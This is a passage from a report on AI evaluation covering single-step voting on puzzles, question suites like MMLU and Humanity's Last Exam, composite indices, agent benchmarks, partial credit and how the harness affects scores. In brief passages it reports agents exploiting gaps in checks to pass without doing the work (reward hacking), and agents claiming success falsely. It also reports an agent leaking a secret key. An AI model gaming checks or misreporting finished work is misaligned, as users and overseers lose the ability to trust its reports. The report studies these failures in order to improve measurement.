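### Splitting a task into single steps

Reasoning models were failing at eight disks, but Meyerson and colleagues completed their million-move puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Each call contained the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return one move and the new position. Ordinary software passed that position to the next call, so the model never had to sustain a long run.

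The system required a lead of three votes for every move, so it made more than three million calls. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Length was a useful sign of error, since about one in ten answers over roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers. Almost every move took only a few rounds of voting, but one took 18.

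Single-move calls avoid the problems that Sinha and colleagues found in long conversations, because the model never sees its old mistakes and the amount of text stays the same from the first move to the last. The error rate per move barely changed in tests with different numbers of disks. Voting on single moves is also cheap. If each call produced several moves, complete answers would agree less often, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

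The method works less well on Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied a similar system to this puzzle, again with the strategy in the prompt. Most moves were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time, too often for voting to help.

Pushkin and Abbé's alternative lets the model look further ahead. When its answers for a move disagree, the system asks for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It throws out sequences that conflict with moves already made, then votes on the move in question. A wrong move often leads to trouble a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to notice and correct it. With GPT-5.2, the two methods solved these shares of the puzzles:

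| Checkers per side | Moves | Voting on single moves | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 almost always solved the 288-move puzzle but never solved the 255-move one, so one hard move in the shorter puzzle mattered more than the 33 extra easy moves in the longer one. The hard moves differed between models, which suggests that a system could get past some of them by switching models.

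### From puzzles to practical work

In all these experiments the goal is exact, and a program can check whether the model has reached it. The supplier request from earlier in the report is less clear, since the "best" supplier might be the cheapest or the fastest. An agent that misinterpreted "best" could carry out all 40 steps correctly and still recommend the wrong supplier.

In most of the experiments, researchers also give the model the plan. Meyerson and colleagues tried having agents divide a problem into parts themselves, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether important practical problems can be split into steps small enough for the method to work. In practical problems, the number of steps is often unknown in advance, and some steps are much harder than others.

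The work inside each run is also nearly uniform. GPT-5's 2,176 steps repeated the same lookup and addition. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. Practical tasks may have several correct plans and many possible actions at each point. They can also tolerate more errors than the running-sum test, which counts any wrong total as a failure of the whole run.

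Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings by reading records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products until it could no longer complete the task. These percentages are based on judgements about why each run failed, without the controlled histories used in the running-sum experiment.

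## Question suites that cover many subjects

Unlike the running-sum test, a question suite contains thousands of short questions on dozens of subjects, and the model answers each one in a separate run. Suites therefore measure the range of subjects a model can handle across many runs. They are easy to mark because most questions have one short correct answer, which a program can check in the same way for every model.

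### MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected them by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. One question is whether bromine is a colourless gas, a red-brown liquid, a colourless liquid or a yellow solid under standard conditions. With four options per question, guessing gives a score of about 25%.

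A suite's overall score depends on whether the tester gives equal weight to each question or to each subject. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects, with between 91 and 1,534 questions per subject. If every question counts equally, the largest subject supplies about 12% of the score and the smallest 0.7%. If every subject counts equally, each supplies 1.8%. Either average can hide low scores in individual subjects. Across the 4,272 models in that analysis, mean accuracy was below 50% on most questions in subjects such as abstract algebra.

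*Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), by Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, introduced BIG-bench, a suite of 204 tasks from 450 contributors that went beyond exam subjects. Because the tasks had different scoring methods, the organisers rescaled each one before averaging, so that 0 meant poor performance and 100 meant very good performance. Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) then picked out 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. OpenAI's Codex model beat the average rater on 17 of them when allowed to write out its reasoning. By 2025 the best models were close to perfect on many of these tasks, and researchers at Google replaced all 23 with harder ones.

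*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, tested 30 models under the same conditions. Developers had been choosing their own tests, so two models often had few results in common. HELM used 16 core test sets, including MMLU, and measured properties such as calibration and toxicity as well as accuracy. It ranked models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beat, averaged over the test sets. A win rate doesn't show how large a model's lead is, and it can change when a new model is added to the comparison. HELM's test sets also became too easy, and its maintainers have since moved to harder ones.

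### Humanity's Last Exam

On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 model scored about 44% in 2020. Leading models had passed 90% by the time *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder replacement. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and about 14% of them include an image or diagram. The questions range from classical mythology to the forces on a block that slides along a rail.

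Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes how the organisers selected the questions. More than 1,000 experts contributed, and software tried each submission on several leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 attempted submissions, about 13,000 got past the models, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. The low scores at launch were therefore partly a product of the selection. They have risen quickly since:

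| Date | Model | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 8.3% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% |

The August figure comes from independent tests in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the November figure comes from Anthropic. The tools may have caused part of the last rise.

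Human experts score around 90% on questions in their own fields, according to Live Science. That is still higher than the best model's score, but no single expert could do nearly as well across 100 subjects.

The organisers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge. In the company's tests, which don't allow tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026. This set may also soon stop separating the best models.

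According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a high score on this kind of test would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could carry out research on its own.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Rejecting every question that models get right also raises the share of remaining questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong official answer, and the models almost never gave that same wrong answer. Reviewers would then have to find about 2,100 faulty questions among the 13,000 that passed the filter, or 16% of them.

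FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for science, checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published research and found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer in full. In a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions by Phan and colleagues, experts disagreed with about 18% of the official answers. If 18% of them were wrong across the whole exam, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 82%, not far above Claude Fable 5.2's result. But the error rate may well differ in other subjects, and experts who disagree with an official answer aren't always right.

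Wrong answer keys seem to distort models' scores more than their rankings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, audited FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of them. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so the Stanford AI Lab uses statistics to find ones that may be flawed. A question is suspicious if, for example, strong models tend to miss it and weak models tend to get it right. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method ranked most suspicious were flawed.

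Leaked questions, by contrast, raise scores. Models learn from web text that may include the test and its answers, so a model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by writing new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the originals.

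The usual defence is to keep questions secret. Scale AI keeps a private set of HLE questions to check whether models do better on the public ones, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in its index in September. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. FutureHouse could find the errors in HLE only because the questions were public.

Even on a clean test, a model's score can depend on the settings used to run it. The Decoder describes an experiment in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond under different settings. A lead of two or three points between models tested by different groups may therefore not reflect a difference in ability.

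### Putting many tests on one scale

Each time a test becomes too easy for models, researchers write a harder one, and the new scores aren't comparable with the old. As *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, this makes it impossible to plot a long-term trend. Composite indices are meant to make that possible again.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D on the same scale. They assume that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

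score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large when a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of the test to passing most of it.

Suppose two models have each taken two of three tests, and α is 1 for all of them:

| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% | not tested | 50% |
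| Model B | not tested | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The averages are equal, but B took harder tests. The formula can recover the difference because both models took the middle test. Rearranged, the formula is C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)), which is about 1 for a score of 73% and about −1 for 27%.

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, Model A's score of 73% on it implies a capability of 1, and A's 27% on the middle test implies a difficulty of 2 for that test. Model B's 73% on the middle test then implies a capability of 3, and B's 27% on the hard test implies a difficulty of 4. The method also predicts the scores missing from the table, with A scoring about 5% on the hard test and B about 95% on the easy one.

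This example has four scores and four unknown values, so the values can be chosen to fit any four scores exactly. Testing whether one number per model is enough requires more results. If B took the easy test and scored 80%, no set of values would fit all five scores exactly.

Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest tests, because when nearly every AI model scores close to zero, researchers can't tell from the data whether a test is hard or extremely hard.

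Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, scores about 142 on the index. It scored 78% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition but 19% on FrontierMath, before the audit. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

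The Artificial Analysis index uses a simpler method than Epoch's. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. Only the general ability quarter consists of broad question sets, namely HLE-Diamond and a 3,000-question test of factual knowledge. Much of the rest requires an agent to write code or produce documents, so the index no longer measures only coverage of subjects. The September 2026 update dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and scores from versions with different tests aren't comparable. Epoch's method can keep old tests because it estimates how easy they are.

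Both indices depend on decisions about what to include. In the Artificial Analysis index, 91 office tasks carry as much weight as 3,000 factual questions, so one office task counts as much as about 33 questions. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence in their index without adding information. They also think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

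### Why scores rise together

One number can summarise many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and they generally do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

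Much of this agreement may come from models improving over time. A model from 2025 beats GPT-2 on almost any test, so any two benchmarks that include both will largely agree. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks that span many release dates, and that some of its estimates rest on few models. A stricter test would compare models of the same age and similar training cost.

The capability estimates also explain about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Both measures have risen with release date, which weakens this as evidence of a link between coverage and task length.

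Models with similar overall scores also differ in their strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for independent patterns in the scores and found one large component, general capability, and a second of borderline significance. Models high on the second component were good at agent tasks but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

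A small difference in ECI could therefore mislead a buyer who wants an agent for software repairs. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and notes that a highly specialised model may have a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

### Ten abilities scored separately

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from a theory of human abilities instead of from existing benchmarks. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. Ten abilities count for 10 percentage points each:

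| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories, which it would need to recall a novel draft the user had shown it the day before. This weakness would hardly affect an MMLU score, since MMLU tests knowledge that models acquired in training. The scores predate the models released in 2026, and they depend on human judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but provide no fixed, automatically marked test,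 so two graders could reach different totals.

The total is the most disputed part. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores treats abilities as interchangeable, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. Multiplying the scores instead, as a geometric mean does, would give both models zero because of one missing ability and hide all the progress between them.

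*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with fixing its ten areas in advance, so nobody can declare success after a system does well on a favourable subset. But the framework leaves out the ability to act independently, and it is unclear whether a model should get credit for something it can do only when a person prompts it.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and search tools as workarounds that can hide a model's weak memory. Not counting such help is reasonable when defining general intelligence, but less so when predicting whether an agent will finish a task. An agent that keeps good notes in a file may complete a week of work even if the underlying model would score zero for memory storage.

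### Separate skills and combined tasks

A good average on separate questions is also weak evidence of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires four successes in a family. Most of this drop would be expected even if errors were independent, since four answers at 97% accuracy would all be correct about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

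Performance on tasks that combine different skills is harder to predict. Suppose a model reads 80% of charts correctly and gets 80% of percentage calculations right, and a task requires it to read a chart and then calculate a percentage from it. Even if each skill works as well in the combined task as it does alone, the model could complete anywhere from 60% to 80% of these tasks. It completes 80% when both skills fail on the same tasks, and 60% when they never do. Each skill may also work less well in the combined task, because the model has to decide which skill to use and when, and to build on its own earlier output, as in the supplier request.

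## Agent benchmarks that mix tools and kinds of work in one run

Testers can set tasks that need several skills at once, so they don't have to estimate how separate skills will combine. Such a benchmark consists of an environment that testers can reset to the same starting state before every run, a set of tools, a limit on steps or time, and a check of the result.

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the agent grades homework that students have emailed as Python files. The agent has to download and run each file, then enter a grade in Canvas, a program for managing courses. The grade is 10 if the file works and 0 if it doesn't. When a student has sent several versions, only the latest counts. A script fills the mailbox and the course with realistic data before the run, and another script checks the result afterwards.

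A check of the final state accepts any route to the right result, but it misses whatever its author didn't think to inspect. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that published a software project as instructed but leaked a secret key with it. Agents can also exploit gaps in a check to pass without doing the work, which is called reward hacking.

### Offering every tool at once

Most agent benchmarks cover one kind of work and supply only the tools for it, so an agent can tell from the tool list what kind of task is coming. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) removed this clue with General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks: 189 search tasks, 130 coding tasks, 75 tasks requiring mathematical reasoning over long texts, and 102 tool-use tasks, such as handling a customer's request.

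Ten models attempted the tasks in two settings. In the specialised setting they had only the tools meant for that benchmark. In the general setting they had the tools for all four kinds of work at once, and had to tell from the request which ones to use. Most models lost roughly 10% to 30% of their score in the general setting:

| Model | Specialised setting | General setting | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
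| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 39.1 | −16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −10% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent drop from 48.4 to 45.0 comes almost entirely from calculating the two averages differently. The 48.4 weights the seven benchmarks equally, while the 45.0, like both of GPT-5's averages, weights the four kinds of work equally. With the four kinds of work weighted equally in both settings, Sonnet 4.5 goes from 45.1 to 45.0.

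The extra tools still lowered its score on MCP-Bench, one of the tool-use benchmarks, from 96.1 to 72.9, but its scores on both search benchmarks rose enough to offset this. Other models' scores fell in different areas. GPT-5 fell from 60.0 to 32.0 on customer service and stayed at 64.0 on mathematical reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its coding scores but fell from 61.3 to 24.0 on mathematical reasoning, so a long list of irrelevant tools may also disrupt work that depends little on choosing the right one.

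Four of the ten models did better on WebVoyager, one of the search benchmarks, when they had all the tools. The gains in search came from using tools from other benchmarks. In one task, an agent limited to web search spent six turns looking for information about a language model and found only a superficial description. With every tool available, the agent found another benchmark's tool for searching Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and retrieved the model's detailed record.

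Li and colleagues then tested whether agents would do better if they worked for longer. They gave the agents increasing amounts of text to work through, and told any that tried to finish early to keep going. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B improved up to 112,000 tokens but did not reliably improve with another 16,000. Scores were higher when agents summarised their progress or GPT-5 reviewed their work, but they still levelled off.

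The instruction to continue probably caused some of this decline, since an agent that already has the right answer can't improve on it but can still change it to a wrong one. A longer history also contains more of the agent's own mistakes, which made new ones more likely in the running-sum experiment. But part of the variation is chance, because each run started from the beginning.

Repeated attempts helped more in principle. Going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half on average, but the agents often couldn't recognise which attempt was correct. Judging each attempt, comparing attempts in pairs and taking a majority vote all did worse than always picking the best attempt would have. As an outside judge, GPT-5 generally did worse than the models judging their own work.

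Each task in General AgentBench still involves only one kind of work, like each part of the supplier request once a tester has split it into four. The benchmark is therefore a realistic test of whether an agent can handle many kinds of work across separate tasks, but weak evidence of whether it can handle them in one run. The ten models tested also date from 2025.

### Tasks that cross applications

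The Tool Decathlon comes closer to the supplier request, because most of its 108 tasks require several applications. It has 32 applications and 604 tools in total, from Google Calendar to professional database software, but fewer than ten of the applications are available in each task. Instructions are often vague, as a real user's might be. In one task, the agent has to update a company's candidate records from a set of CVs and infer the format from the existing entries, because the instructions don't specify one.

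In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest success rate, 38.6%, and averaged 20.2 turns per task. The best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, succeeded on 20.1% of tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute many failures to long contexts and to mistakes in calling tools.

*OSWorld 2.0* has much longer tasks. In one, the agent has to claim back travel expenses. It reads the company's policy, finds the right amounts on cluttered receipts, matches them with emails and bank records, and recovers an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives during the run and changes what the claim should contain. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

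Models tested in June 2026 did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of the tasks that should take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Each group contains few tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the decline is clear.

The agents usually had no trouble operating the programs, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the run, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They were weakest when they had to work out or keep track of something that wasn't on the screen, such as which of two conflicting records was current. Less than 7% of their activity was detecting and fixing their own mistakes.

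Scores have risen since, although test conditions vary. OpenAI reports average partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on the offline part of the benchmark. Steel lists a partial score of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's modified version of the test. An agent from Simular, which helped create the benchmark, had a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.25% of tasks.

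Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, tested newer models on more kinds of device. Their benchmark has 48 tasks on each of six platforms, plus 12 that use a desktop computer and an Android phone together. These are the success rates, in percent, of the three strongest models and of people who hadn't seen the tasks before:

| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
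| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 |
| Computer and phone | 83.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| Average of the rows | 77.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 58.6 |

All three models beat people on Linux, but the best trailed people by 25.6 points on macOS and 33.5 on iOS. People's results varied much less between platforms. An agent's success on one platform is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on another, even when the work is similar.

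The tasks take people an average of 67.5 steps but only about three minutes and 20 seconds, far less time than tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take. Only 53 of the 300 tasks count as cross-application workflows, so the overall score mostly measures platform coverage.

The 12 tasks that use two devices are a better test of variety within a run. The agent edits a file on the phone, moves it to the computer, builds a document there and sends results back to the phone. Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten of the 12, matching people's success rate, while GPT-6 Astra completed seven and Gemini 4 Argon six. With so few tasks, the gaps between the models could easily be due to chance.

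Some agents failed even though most of their steps were right. One submitted the same bank transfer twice. A second agent made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Shen and colleagues found that agents also lost information they had copied from one application to another. The test setup may have contributed to this, because agents saw only the current screen and their three most recent steps and screenshots.

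Other benchmarks vary how an agent works as well as which programs it uses. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes one, WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks combine graphical programs, a command line, code and a web browser. The supplier request needs this kind of combination.

### Partial credit and complete results

Long tasks raise a problem of scoring. If only a complete result counts, an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that never got started. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which appeared in July, therefore divided each of 46 command-line tasks into graded parts. Each part k gets a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the total is the weighted average:

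R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Suppose an agent completes the web research, the spreadsheet and the script in the supplier request, but sends the email to the wrong firm. Its score R is 0.75 if the four parts have equal weight, and 0.5 if the email counts three times as much as each of the other parts. The benchmark usually counts a task as solved if R is at least 0.95.

Seventeen models each had 90 minutes per task. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 13 of the 46 tasks, nine of them perfectly. Across all models, only 50 runs (6.4%) passed by scoring at least 0.95. Another 62.8% made real progress but fell short, including 90 runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Kimi K2.6 solved no tasks but had five runs in that range, so its pass rate alone would not distinguish it from a model that had made no progress.

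The average run lasted 88.9 minutes, so many agents simply ran out of time. Others stopped too early or didn't check their work properly.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repaired faults in the original tasks, added 31 new ones and raised the time limit to three hours. Its 77 tasks cover 13 domains, including chip design, climate data, games and legal work. In one, the agent must handle four legal matters in 70 stages, using about 600 documents. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and must write a program that behaves the same way on hidden cases.

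GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks, or 48.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 32 and Kimi K3 with 17. Astra and Sol were much closer in average score, which includes partial credit, at 0.69 and 0.67. Sol was slightly ahead on the older type of task, so Astra's lead came from reconstructing programs.

Repairs and extra time also affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of the 46 original tasks in July and 14 of 47 almost identical ones in October. Across all 15 models in the October test, 42% of successes came after the first hour, so a one-hour limit would have made many agents look less capable.

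Twenty-four of the tasks were not solved by any model. Half of these require the agent to find and fix faults in an existing analysis, which takes a long period of testing and revising. Runs with more frequent file edits tended to score higher, while runs with long stretches of repeated commands tended to score lower. Some agents damaged their earlier work, especially in games and puzzles, but more often agents made steady progress without reaching a solution.

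Agents were poor at telling when they had finished. GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed success after only seven minutes, and it averaged 24 such claims in runs it never solved. Across all the models, 92% of success claims came from runs that never passed. The harness checked every claim and sent the agent back to work if the task was unfinished. Someone who accepted the first claim would often have received incomplete work, so the published scores depend partly on having a reliable checker throughout the run.

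For each model, tasks that it never solved accounted for between 83% and 99% of the estimated cost. GPT-6 Astra cost about $101 per solved task and $664 per unsolved one, at list prices and without the discount that providers often give for resending the same text.

Partial credit is better than a pass rate at showing which agents are close to succeeding, and it shows improvement earlier. On the 30 reconstruction tasks, the average score was 0.653 with partial credit and 0.221 without it. But a score of 0.653 doesn't mean that a user could use 65% of the work, because the score depends on how the testers divide a task and how much weight they give each part. For example, if an agent makes four of five travel bookings correctly but gets the flight home wrong, the other four may be useless.

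Partial scores also don't measure step accuracy. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have 27 checkpoints on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would almost never have passed all 27. But it completed 20.6% of tasks, because its failures were concentrated in some of them.

The share of tasks an agent completes in full is the better guide for someone who wants to delegate a whole task. Partial scores are more useful to developers and to people who plan to check and finish the work themselves.

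### Long runs of simple decisions

A run can also be long without any difficult step. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang and colleagues, every model in the original tests had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating the same actions.

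These failures happen because the agent loses track of its work, not because it lacks knowledge. An agent that can place an order correctly may still place it twice if it loses the record of the first one. The token count is less informative because a harness may resend the growing history at every step. Runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* averaged 27.3 million tokens in three hours for this reason.

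Wang and colleagues also looked for where errors entered 95 failed runs by teams of agents on other tasks. The first harmful error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An AI model did the annotation, and many of the runs had only about ten steps. Still, the pattern fits the vending business, where an agent could catch a forgotten order by checking its records against the stock.

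### How the harness changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. Its environments resemble small video games. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the benchmark, says an agent has to explore efficiently, learn as it plays and set its own goals when the objective isn't clear. At launch in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%, while people could solve all the environments.

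By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra did better with the adapted harness, and the whole test cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

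This led to a dispute about which score should count. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI announced an era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score, when the same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's own software, the standard harness. The argument for the standard harness is that every model gets the same minimal setup, so a developer can't raise its score by improving the software and then present the result as progress in the model. Using the same setup also makes scores from different developers easier to compare.

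OpenAI replies that a benchmark always tests a model together with some technical setup. It argues that its own settings are closer to how people use the model and contain nothing aimed at ARC-AGI-3. A minimal harness may also put some models at a disadvantage, because discarding reasoning does more harm to models that rely on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier stage of the dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI reported that it beat Opus 5 when OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to the model through an older interface.

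OpenAI has the better argument if the question is how much present systems can do in one run. People use a model with a harness, which normally includes memory, so 100% fairly describes the GPT-6.2 Astra system's performance on these games. The standard score is a narrower measure of how well a model performs when it can rely only on its own notes. That is still useful, because a model that needs less support may adapt better to a setup its developer didn't design.

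Success with a harness built for one benchmark is weak evidence that the same system could do other kinds of work. The winning entry in ARC Prize's first milestone competition used a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem and wrote Python to play it. Such entries show that a small model with the right software can play a game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists them separately as purpose-built.

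Harnesses usually make less difference than they did on ARC-AGI-3. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, tested 104 everyday tasks that can combine web research, file editing and the production of a document or presentation. With the same model throughout, GLM-5.2, they added two features to a harness that already managed memory:

| Harness | Score (0 to 1) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
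| Neither feature | 0.771 | 28 minutes |
| Splits the task into parts | 0.804 | 38 minutes |
| Checks and repairs the final result | 0.804 | 30 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 minutes |

Both features together raised the score by 0.05 and roughly doubled the time taken. Changing the model made a bigger difference, with scores in the full harness ranging from 0.613 to 0.821. A language model did the grading, so small differences deserve some caution. The simple harness scored higher than the full one on 12 tasks, which means extra structure can lower scores.

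In the scientific tasks that Wiedmann and colleagues tested, the information in the prompt had a larger effect than the time limit or the size of the model. Extra time helped mainly when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. Asking agents to verify their answers hardly changed how much they checked, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. Some failures that look like limits of the model may therefore be fairly easy to fix in the harness.

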